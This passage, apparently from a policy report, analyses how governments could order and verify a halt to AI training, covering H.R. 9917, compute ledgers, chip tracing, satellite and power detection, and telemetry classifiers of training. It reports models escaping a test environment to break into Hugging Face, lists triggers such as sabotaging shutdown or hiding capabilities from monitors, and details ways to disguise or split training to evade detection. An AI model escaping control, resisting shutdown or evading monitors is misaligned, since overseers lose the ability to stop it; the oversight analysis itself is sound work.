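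An order against a known project is probably best written to name the project and cover everything derived from it, with a computing limit on other undeclared training as a backstop. Capability measurements seem more useful for deciding when to issue or lift an order than for checking compliance from day to day, because they depend on tests that the developer usually runs.

### Existing and proposed powers

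The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the company that provides a model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it ask the company to take measures to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a company that refuses can be fined. Under the Act's timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

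These powers apply mainly to products. Article 93 does not mention ending a training run, and the Act generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Act's clearest power to stop research covers tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out recruitment software on real applicants. Under Article 76, national authorities can suspend or end such a test after a serious incident or if it breaks the Act's conditions.

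The US government has used export controls to restrict access to models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department temporarily used this power against Anthropic in June. That measure did not address training.

H.R. 9917 would create a more specific power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to a company that operates a system above the $100 million computing threshold, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial users would be exempt. Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents to DHS within 15 days of learning of them.

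The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lists four triggers for an emergency order:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

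Under the bill, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a response proportionate to the incident after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could stop short of a shutdown and instead require the company to slow the system, reduce the computing power allocated to it, disable one capability or move users to an earlier version. Once the company confirms that it has complied, DHS must verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic method. This duty is the bill's best feature, since the rules described earlier for the FDA's hold and the federal stop-work clause contain nothing comparable.

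Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of very broad support for kill switches but calls the evidence less clear than for some other measures. Overriding a presidential veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

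Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a power to block training itself, in an essay of 30 November 2026 that sets out five principles for legislation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes his call for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, reproduces a summary in which developers must assess risks before training begins, and the government can use a defined administrative process to block internal training and internal use as well as release.

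Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the period, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The rule restricts what a company may use a finished model for, so it is hard to check, like other definitions by purpose. Power readings might show that the model was running, but an inspector would need internal logs to learn whether it was helping with the next model or answering customers. Compliance would be easier to check if the law banned all internal uses except those on a declared list. For now the waiting period is one executive's proposal, and no bill contains it in the form he describes.

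### Would H.R. 9917 reach internal research?

H.R. 9917 might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them still in internal testing, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in such a test. Anadolu Agency also doubts that the bill would have applied.

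The bill's wording leaves unclear whether the breach counts as a covered incident, which must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws). The breach does not count if "outside" refers to what the developer was doing, because OpenAI was running a test, but it does count if "outside" refers to where the models acted, because Hugging Face's live systems were not part of the test. The second reading fits the bill's aim better, but DHS should not have to argue the point for the first time during an emergency.

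It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. An unreleased model can meet the bill's definition of a covered system, which depends only on the cost of computing. But the company must also offer "such technology" to others and earn $500 million from it. If the phrase means the company's large AI systems in general, OpenAI's commercial products could bring its internal models under the bill. If it means the particular model, the bill covers no unreleased models. Even a successful new product would then not be covered until the following calendar year, by which time its developer may have replaced it.

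A company that trains large models and sells nothing falls outside the bill on both readings. Anthropic's June framework handles this case better. According to The Decoder, a developer above the computing threshold would qualify if it had $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

DHS could fix the coverage test without Congress, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The bill doesn't require DHS to update the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to fix the exclusion for testing.

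Neither repair would give DHS a general power to stop research. An emergency order requires an incident that has already happened, so DHS could not halt a training run on the grounds that the finished model would be too dangerous. The actions the bill lists also concern running models rather than training them. The list is not exhaustive, so DHS might argue that halting further training was a proportionate response to an incident, but the company would have a reasonable case on appeal.

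### The argument over a government stop power

The sponsors argue that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so their developers must be able to stop them and the government needs clear authority to order a stop. Anadolu Agency reports that Moran wants development to continue but argues people must keep the ability to control the technology. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu adds that advanced models are already hacking other companies without permission.

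Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. The 15-day reporting period supports his point, because DHS might not hear of an incident until well after the damage is done. His objection is weaker for a training run that lasts months.

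Thierer also expects companies to meet the federal minimum and stop competing on safety, and he warns that the law would burden American developers but not Chinese ones. The second point is a serious objection to a long national halt on research. It is much weaker against an order to switch off a system that has already escaped its operator's control, because keeping such a system running gives a developer little competitive advantage.

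His strongest objection is that officials could abuse the power. He considers a mandatory kill switch over an information technology extraordinarily dangerous and a threat to free speech. Freedom Bunker reports a related criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei's plan says little about how to control the regulator.

H.R. 9917 only partly addresses the risk of abuse. DHS would have to report each order to Congress, and a company could petition a federal appeals court. But the Secretary who issued the order would also conduct the first review, the order would stay in force during that review, and a lack of response within five days would count as a refusal. The bill sets no deadline for the court. A quick review by someone outside DHS would reduce the risk without allowing the work to continue during the appeal.

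### A model order

A stop order also has to cover work that no person is doing. Job schedulers start queued jobs overnight, and AI agents can write code and submit jobs on their own. If the order addresses only staff, the research may continue after they have all stopped working.

The following order is for a fictional company, Northmere Laboratory, which is training a model called Heron-3. The issuing body is the Authority.

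1. Northmere shall stop all training of Heron-3, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and of any model that starts from Heron-3's files or learns from its outputs. It shall not run any other training above 10²³ FLOP, counting all stages together, without the Authority's written permission.
2. Northmere may continue to serve its older model, Heron-2, to customers and to run the safety tests in the attached list, within the chip limits given there.
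3. This order applies at every site where Northmere, its affiliates or its contractors do this work, including rented computing. Within 24 hours Northmere shall give the Authority a full list of these sites and suppliers and send each supplier a copy of the order.
4. The work shall end by 18:00 UTC on 3 March. Northmere may save Heron-3's current state before then.
5. By the same hour, Northmere shall instruct its staff to stop, cancel all queued and scheduled jobs for the forbidden work, and stop every AI agent that is doing this work. It shall withdraw the access that would let any agent restart it.
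6. Northmere shall preserve all weights, scheduler logs, telemetry, code, staff messages and agent records that concern Heron-3. It shall list every copy of the weights, deposit their hashes with the Authority, and make or move no copy without permission.
7. By 18:00 UTC on 4 March, the chief executive and the head of computing shall sign a statement of when each job ended and which jobs are still running under clause 2. They shall renew it every week.
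8. The Authority's inspectors may enter any site under clause 3 without notice, read and copy the records under clause 6, and interview staff in private. Northmere shall secure these rights in its contracts with suppliers.
9. The order remains in force until the Authority lifts it in writing. Northmere may apply to resume when it has corrected the faults in the attached notice and an independent assessor has confirmed the corrections. The Authority shall answer within 30 days, and its silence is not permission.

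## Accounting for every chip and looking for undeclared ones

The model order requires Northmere to list its sites, keep its logs and sign a statement of when each job ended. To test that statement, an inspector has to find out what all of the company's chips did after the deadline, including those that never worked on Heron-3. The inspector does this through compute accounting, which means calculating the available hours of chip time, subtracting the hours the company can explain, and investigating the rest.

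The method covers only chips that the inspector knows about. Searching for others requires sales records, cloud companies' customer files, electricity data and satellite images, which give much rougher estimates.

### Building the ledger

The inspector lists every accelerator by model, serial number and location, then compares the list with purchase invoices and visits a sample of the racks. The list should also include chips in crates or awaiting repair, since the company can install them later.

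The list should show the chips as they were on a date before the order takes effect. The inspectors in Iran took their baseline more than three months too late. A company that learns of an order in advance could also move chips before the count. The best baseline therefore comes from records made for other purposes, such as delivery notes and old scheduler logs.

The baseline should include normal patterns of use. If 7% of the chips usually sit idle and that share rises to 15% on the first day of the order, the stopped project's chips may be waiting for new work, but they are still the first ones to check.

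From then on, every job needs a log entry that records who ran it, on which chips and for how long. If the company owns several kinds of chip, the inspector can add up the entries in H100-equivalents, but the right conversion ratio depends on the work, and a company could choose one that understates its capacity. For example, a company with 5,000 new chips could reduce its declared capacity by 2,500 H100-equivalents by rating each chip at 2 instead of 2.5. An inspector can avoid most of this problem by balancing the hours for each type of chip separately and converting only afterwards, for instance to compare a job with a limit in FLOP.

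The last step is to reconcile the hours:

**unexplained GPU-hours = (number of chips × hours in the period) − logged use − confirmed idle time**

Reported idle time needs confirmation because it is the easiest entry to fake. A power meter can confirm fairly cheaply that a rack is switched off.

A small remainder does not prove compliance, because the hours still balance if someone logs a forbidden training run as customer traffic. The ledger is useful only alongside checks of what the logged jobs actually did.

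The rules must also define which activities count against a limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for making accounting standards practical and hard to game without discouraging responsible risk management. If safety tests used up a company's computing allowance, for example, the company would have a reason to run fewer of them. For a stop order, the simplest approach is probably to record every hour of computing but apply the limit only to the forbidden kinds of work.

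### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

A worked-out scheme for such a ledger appeared on 17 November 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database covering all the GPU-hours it uses. Every entry would record the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the work:

- A research job has a named owner, its code and datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents that it started. If an agent started the job, the entry identifies that agent.
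- An entry for customer use has the customer's access key or login, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the exchange later feeds into training. It also has a transcript, unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no data.
- The company's own use of its models has the same fields, plus a link to any AI research jobs that the model launched.
- Monitoring, such as a program that checks for misuse, has a link to the work it monitors.

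The links between jobs would be especially useful under a stop order, because an agent can start a job that starts ten more. An inspector who found one forbidden job could follow the links to the rest. But given the state of the leading companies' records, someone would have to build much of this database first.

Next, the company uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the entries into capabilities research and everything else. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and they include generating or filtering data for such work. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. An order against one named project would need only a simpler rule, because the reviewers would just have to decide whether a job belongs to that project.

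The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines kept ready to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. In the example disclosure for a company that is not slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 2% to customer use that feeds back into training, 19% to other customer use, 4% to misuse classifiers, and 4% to other research. The remaining 7% is idle.

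Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios and an estimated error rate. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, which would also list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that are not capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use.

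That sample is more powerful than it may sound. If forbidden work makes up a share *s* of the compute in the sampled group, and the auditor recognises it whenever it is drawn, then

**chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *s*)³⁰**

For a 10% share the chance is about 96%, and splitting the work into many small projects does not lower it, because the draw is weighted by compute. For a 1% share the chance is 26% in one fortnight and 84% over six fortnights. The formula is optimistic because the company writes the descriptions, so an auditor would need to compare them with the code and logs.

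Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then move them to financial filings or a regulation with serious penalties. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge, and that a company could gradually start misclassifying work without anyone intending to deceive. But they expect a chief executive who is liable for a false disclosure to check the figures much more carefully.

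### How much work a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under that much pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, though they did not measure this at an audited company. Their estimate is close to the 0.059 that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated for power traces under their stronger conditions, but the methods differ and the match may be a coincidence.

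Suppose Northmere has 20,000 chips. Over 14 days, or 336 hours, they provide 6.72 million GPU-hours. The table shows a possible ledger in which the full 6% is unexplained.

| Use over 14 days | GPU-hours | Equivalent number of chips running throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Heron-2 to customers | 4,704,000 | 14,000 |
| Permitted safety tests | 672,000 | 2,000 |
| Other permitted research | 470,400 | 1,400 |
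| Confirmed idle time | 470,400 | 1,400 |
| Unexplained | 403,200 | 1,200 |
| Total | 6,720,000 | 20,000 |

The unexplained time is equal to 1,200 chips running for the whole fortnight. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they would perform

403,200 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

At that rate, a hidden run would take about eight months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The audit could rule out a run of that size within a 90-day order if the work stayed on the declared chips and the 6% estimate is right. It could not rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which 1,200 chips would reach in 24 days. It also could not check the model order's limit of 10²³ FLOP on undeclared training. The error would have to be about 1% to rule out a run of that size within a fortnight, and below 0.2% to rule one out over twelve weeks.

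The accounting must become more precise the longer a stop order lasts, because a hidden job adds to its total computing use every day. Inspectors should therefore add up the unexplained hours over the whole order as well as judging each fortnight separately. Honest mistakes will tend to vary from one period to the next, while a hidden training run will leave unexplained or misclassified hours in period after period.

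The same percentage error is also much more worrying at a larger company. If a company has a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under five days. At a company of that size, an inspector would do better to audit each cluster separately and concentrate on those that can support a large training run.

The scheme is better suited to slowing research than to stopping it. The blog version of Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) discusses a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027. With an error of six percentage points, the true share could be 21%, which is still far below the 66% in its example of a company that is not slowing down. Under a complete stop the permitted share is zero, so an error of the same size could hide the whole forbidden project.

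### Unauthorised mining on research supercomputers

Unauthorized cryptocurrency mining provides some evidence of how computer owners discover work they did not permit. Mining means doing huge numbers of calculations in return for digital coins. Like a forbidden research job, it needs a lot of computing, and the person responsible has a reason to hide it.

*OIG SAR 50* (2014), a report by the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes a researcher who used more than $150,000 worth of NSF-supported supercomputer time at two universities to produce bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He said he was testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both noted that he had worked remotely and might have tried to hide his activity, in part by reaching one machine through a site in Europe.

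The inspector general learned of the misuse through reports, but did not explain how the universities first noticed it. The researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended him from government funding. Six months later, NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) recommended a three-year ban and recovery of the costs, but said there was not enough evidence to establish criminal intent.

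The second case took place at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where a man mined Ethereum and Monero in January and February 2018, according to Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty*. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) reports that CSIRO had hired him as a contractor that January to work on data archiving and software support. He mined about A$9,400 worth of cryptocurrency on the supercomputers, at a cost of at least A$76,000.

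CSIRO discovered the mining because it was seriously impairing the agency's systems. CSIRO reported the impairment to the police at once, and they searched the man's home in March. He pleaded guilty in February 2020, and that September a court sentenced him to 15 months' imprisonment, to be served in the community.

The official accounts of the two cases don't credit a comparison of computing capacity with logged use for finding the misuse. The first was discovered because someone reported it, and the second because it disrupted other people's work. A project that continued despite a stop order might not be discovered in either way, because its staff would already have legitimate accounts and the company could set aside chips for them. CSIRO and the universities were also victims of the misuse, so they had every reason to investigate. An AI company that breaches an order with its leaders'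 approval has an incentive not to investigate.

An audit with a 6% error could also easily miss a $150,000 job. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that sum would buy 75,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.1% of the total in Northmere's ledger for the fortnight.

### Tracing chips from sale to owner

Even a perfect ledger for Northmere's 20,000 chips would not reveal another 5,000 in a building Northmere never mentioned. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that developers could get around essentially any restriction on the inputs to AI research by moving forbidden work to poorly monitored compute. That includes rules that do not mention computing, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period. Lifland reports medium confidence in his arguments, but this one seems hard to dispute.

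*How to Catch a GPU* divides the problem into keeping known chips under control, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing undeclared chips. It concludes that the search for undeclared chips is the first of the three to fail as violations require less computing.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global chip registry, a record of every transfer, identity checks on buyers and location checks on chips after sale. They wrote the paper as a plan for a worldwide pause and acknowledge that some of its mechanisms, particularly those that require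 hardware changes, are not ready.

Governments already collect some of the necessary records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a region's chip imports with what its declared data centres could plausibly need. It also proposes that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, much as they report suspected money laundering. One precedent it cites is the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks who buys exported defence equipment and how it is used, both before and after shipment.

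The available data on existing chips has large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. At the speed in the earlier example, a million chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours. That is a theoretical extreme, because a million chips would be hard to hide in one place, but sales records alone still cannot rule out a forbidden run.

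Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, either. In a separate project, Epoch AI searched for large data centres that it could verify from public sources, and the ones it found house only about 15% of the world's AI chips. A government with access to building permits and customs files should be able to locate considerably more.

The search is narrower when an order applies to one company. An inspector can ask the main chip makers, server builders and cloud companies what they supplied to that company and its affiliates, then compare their answers with the company's declaration. This method is weakest if the company obtained chips through intermediaries that the inspector has not connected to it.

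### Rented chips and jobs split across accounts

An organisation that rents chips leaves no purchase record for them, so the inspector needs the cloud company's customer files. A US rule of 16 November 2026 may make such files more common. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s or their equivalent. Data centres must answer questions about their customers, and the government treats any that don't answer as potentially in violation.

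This rule is an export control, not a stop order. An enforcer could use the same kind of records, but they would have gaps. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States and doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it. The threshold also allows a good deal of work. At the speed in the earlier example, 760 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days.

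A customer could also divide a large job among several accounts so that no part looks large. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank transfers to avoid reporting rules. The parts may run one after another, each continuing from the previous part's partly trained model, or at the same time, regularly exchanging results. The paper also considers jobs disguised as another kind of work, which a monitor would have to detect by identifying the type of work rather than by adding up usage across accounts.

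Their solution relies on records that cloud companies, for the most part, have. To reserve machines, a customer must state how many it wants and for how long. Providers also measure network traffic and energy use to keep their equipment running, and they know who pays. They do not normally collect the customer's code or data, and doing so would violate the customer's privacy. If providers reported large jobs to one another or to a central body, using a consistent identifier for each customer, an investigator could add up the parts of a job split among them.

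Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they assume that fewer than ten cloud companies will be able to host the largest training runs and that those companies will share reports across borders. They acknowledge that cross-border sharing is mainly a political problem. If a job moved from a participating provider to one that shares nothing, the record would be incomplete.

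Their standard of success is also too lenient for most stop orders. They assume a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months, and count a method as effective if it forces a violator to take three years or more. Under a 90-day order, the investigator needs to find the connected accounts within weeks, so cloud companies would have to report jobs as they start. A monthly or quarterly summary could arrive after the work had finished.

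Splitting a job among distant sites used to be technically very difficult, because the chips must exchange so much data. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this communication about 500-fold with similar results. Those experiments trained small models on just four servers with eight H100s each, and it was not known whether the method would work for the largest models. If it does, the number of chips in one place will be a weaker indication of the size of the job.

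### Power records and satellite images

Chips that a company owns and keeps at a secret site need power and cooling. A data centre's electricity use is high and fairly constant day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But *How to Catch a GPU* points out that some industrial plants and telephone exchanges also have constant loads, as do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. An electricity company's records can therefore show which places to check, but not what is inside them. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to catch only large violations.

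Satellites can monitor data centres without the cooperation of the country or company under investigation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined ordinary visible-light and near-infrared images of a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. At a resolution of about 50 centimetres, an analyst can identify the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the large round fans of cooling towers. A series of images also shows how quickly construction is progressing. The study found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and the activity visible on the ground, which is a reason not to rely on announcements.

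The images could not show the chips, and the Federation of American Scientists accepts earlier critics' argument that the number, type and power use of chips are hard to determine from above. It maintains that the images are still useful for rough estimates of capacity. The study concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features. Even some large sites are harder to assess, since substations in hot countries may be indoors.

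In enforcing a stop order, these images are more useful for finding new sites than for checking known ones, because a site looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing.

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest site that satellites can practically detect at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

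The table shows these outward signs and how long each site would need for a forbidden run, assuming the speed per chip used throughout.

| Chips at one site | Approximate power | Signs visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large halls, substation, rows of generators | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 3 days | 29 days |
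| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none | 9.5 months | 8 years |

Undeclared sites of around 1,000 chips are therefore the biggest problem for an order with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They could exceed that limit within a month, and neither satellites nor power records would reliably distinguish them from other buildings. A 6% error at Northmere, the declared cluster, could hide a similar number of chips, about 1,200. An order with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is much easier to enforce, because a site would probably need several thousand chips to reach it within a few months.

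The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mainly from one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and several methods at once. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

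## Telling forbidden computing work from permitted work

Under the model order, Northmere may keep serving Heron-2 to customers and running its listed safety tests. In the example ledger, that work occupies 16,000 of the company's 20,000 chips, so an inspector cannot tell whether the company obeyed just by seeing that chips are busy. Someone may also have logged forbidden work as permitted work, so the inspector cannot rely on the ledger alone and has to find out what the chips were doing.

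Less intrusive monitoring methods give less detail. A power sensor reveals few company secrets, but it cannot identify the model. Identifying the model requires checking code, data or weights, which an AI company has strong reasons to keep from outsiders. Much of the research in this field is about how to check this material without disclosing it.

### Recognising training from telemetry

Workload classification starts with recordings of jobs whose type is known. A statistical model learns which patterns go with each type, then labels new recordings.

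Training looks different from inference because it involves extra steps. When a model answers a question, the chip runs a forward pass, which turns the input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found this update the easiest part of training to recognise. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw briefly drops.

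Some of the earlier experiments used research supercomputers. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to help administrators notice misuse such as bitcoin mining, which had occurred on NSF-supported machines. They put one power sensor on the supply to a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran programs that imitate common scientific calculations. The computers had ordinary processors, not AI accelerators, and nobody tried to hide what was running. When other jobs shared the rack, how accurately programs could be identified depended on the program and the number of jobs.

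They observe that 10 to 50 applications make up 60 to 80% of the workload at many computing centres. The list of permitted work under a stop order would probably be short too, so an inspector could look for jobs that don't resemble anything on it, without knowing in advance what every forbidden job looks like.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used GPU records from a working research cluster to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network a job was training. Accuracy was lowest in the first minute of a job, probably because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. The experiment suggests that such records could expose a job that trains a different kind of network from the one declared. Every job in the set was a training job, so the experiment does not show whether the method can separate training from inference.

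Two studies from 2026 tested whether measurements of a chip can distinguish work that a stop order forbids from work that it permits. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip and tested their classifier on AI models that were not in its training data.

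| Experiment | Measurement | Test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Electric current to a rack of 36 computers | 12 programs, 50 runs each | At best, 97% of identifications were correct and the classifier found 95% of a program's runs |
| Tang and colleagues | Seven GPU readings over 60 seconds | 3,430 training jobs | 93% accuracy at best, 83% in the first minute |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in GPU readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work |
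| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current to one H200 GPU, ten million times a second | 930 recordings of five seconds each | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |

Both 2026 studies also included training that the researchers had disguised. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 92% of the time on average against kinds of disguise it had not seen before, but it caught fewer than half the cases of the hardest kind. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three kinds of disguise and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%, but the researchers designed it after seeing what the classifier had missed, so it may do less well against new disguises. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would reduce how much disguised training could be done during a 90-day order.

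The bigger weakness of built-in readings is that the chip owner's software collects them. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering and signs them on their way to the inspector. Nobody has yet shown that such a complete system works. A separate probe avoids the problem, but someone has to install it and probably guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their probe on one chip, and Northmere has 20,000.

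### What a false-alarm rate means in practice

An accuracy of 98% sounds high enough to enforce an order, but most of the jobs that an inspector screens will be lawful. Suppose 100,000 lawful jobs go through a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100,000 permitted jobs would produce 100 false alarms, which a small team could review. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06%, they would produce 3,060. If there were also ten forbidden jobs and the classifier flagged them all, about one flag in 300 would be correct at the 3.06% rate, compared with one in eleven at the 0.1% rate.

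Their rate also applies to samples of about 30 seconds, not to whole jobs. An hour-long job contains 120 such samples, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 98%. Errors within a job are probably correlated, which would make the true figure lower. Even so, the inspector should judge a job on its whole record rather than open an investigation over a single flagged sample.

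Rahman and Tajdari point out that a user can adjust the classifier's threshold. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to catch more of it, while a cloud company would want to avoid falsely accusing its customers. I would be reluctant to let either treat a flag as proof of a breach.

 A flag is better used as a reason to open the job's records.

### Limiting traffic between servers

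Another approach is to make large-scale training impractical on the chips that serve customers by capping the traffic between servers. Developers usually train a large model by running copies of it on many servers. After each training step, the copies exchange gradients, the changes each copy has calculated for the weights. Serving customers requires much less traffic between servers, so a cap could make training extremely slow without disrupting service.

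Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* using two servers with two A100 chips each. Training runs on two language models of different designs sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Answering text questions sent an average of about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less. Image generation came closest to the proposed cap of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes.

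The cap would be far more severe for a large model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so its gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. Sending one set of gradients at 1 megabyte a second would take more than 15 days, whereas a training step normally lasts around ten seconds.

But by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate, a group of 72 chips serving the same model could need about 1.4 megabytes a second, which is over the cap. The cap suits their small cluster, and a real site would need its own limit. That limit could be much higher and still hinder training, because even at 100 megabytes a second, each exchange of gradients would take nearly four hours.

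They also tried a published training method that cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts were still far larger than any in their text inference. Better low-communication methods could eventually bring training traffic below a workable limit.

Loading a model onto the servers also exceeds the cap, so the rules need an exception for it. They suggest, among other options, first sending the weights to a server that the inspector trusts, which confirms that the model is allowed. Under a stop order, this check could be more valuable than the cap, because the inspector could compare the file's hash with Heron-2's before any chip receives the file.

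Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install the software version of the cap within a couple of weeks. They also call it trivially easy to falsify, because the developer's own machines measure and report the traffic. Separate network hardware under the inspector's control would be more convincing. Even with that hardware, the inspector could not use a cap to tell which of two models a server is running, and the cap would not prevent training that fits inside one server. At Northmere, the cap would suit the 14,000 chips that serve customers. It would be of little use on the chips assigned to other permitted research, because some of that research may require training models.

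### Reading job logs and code

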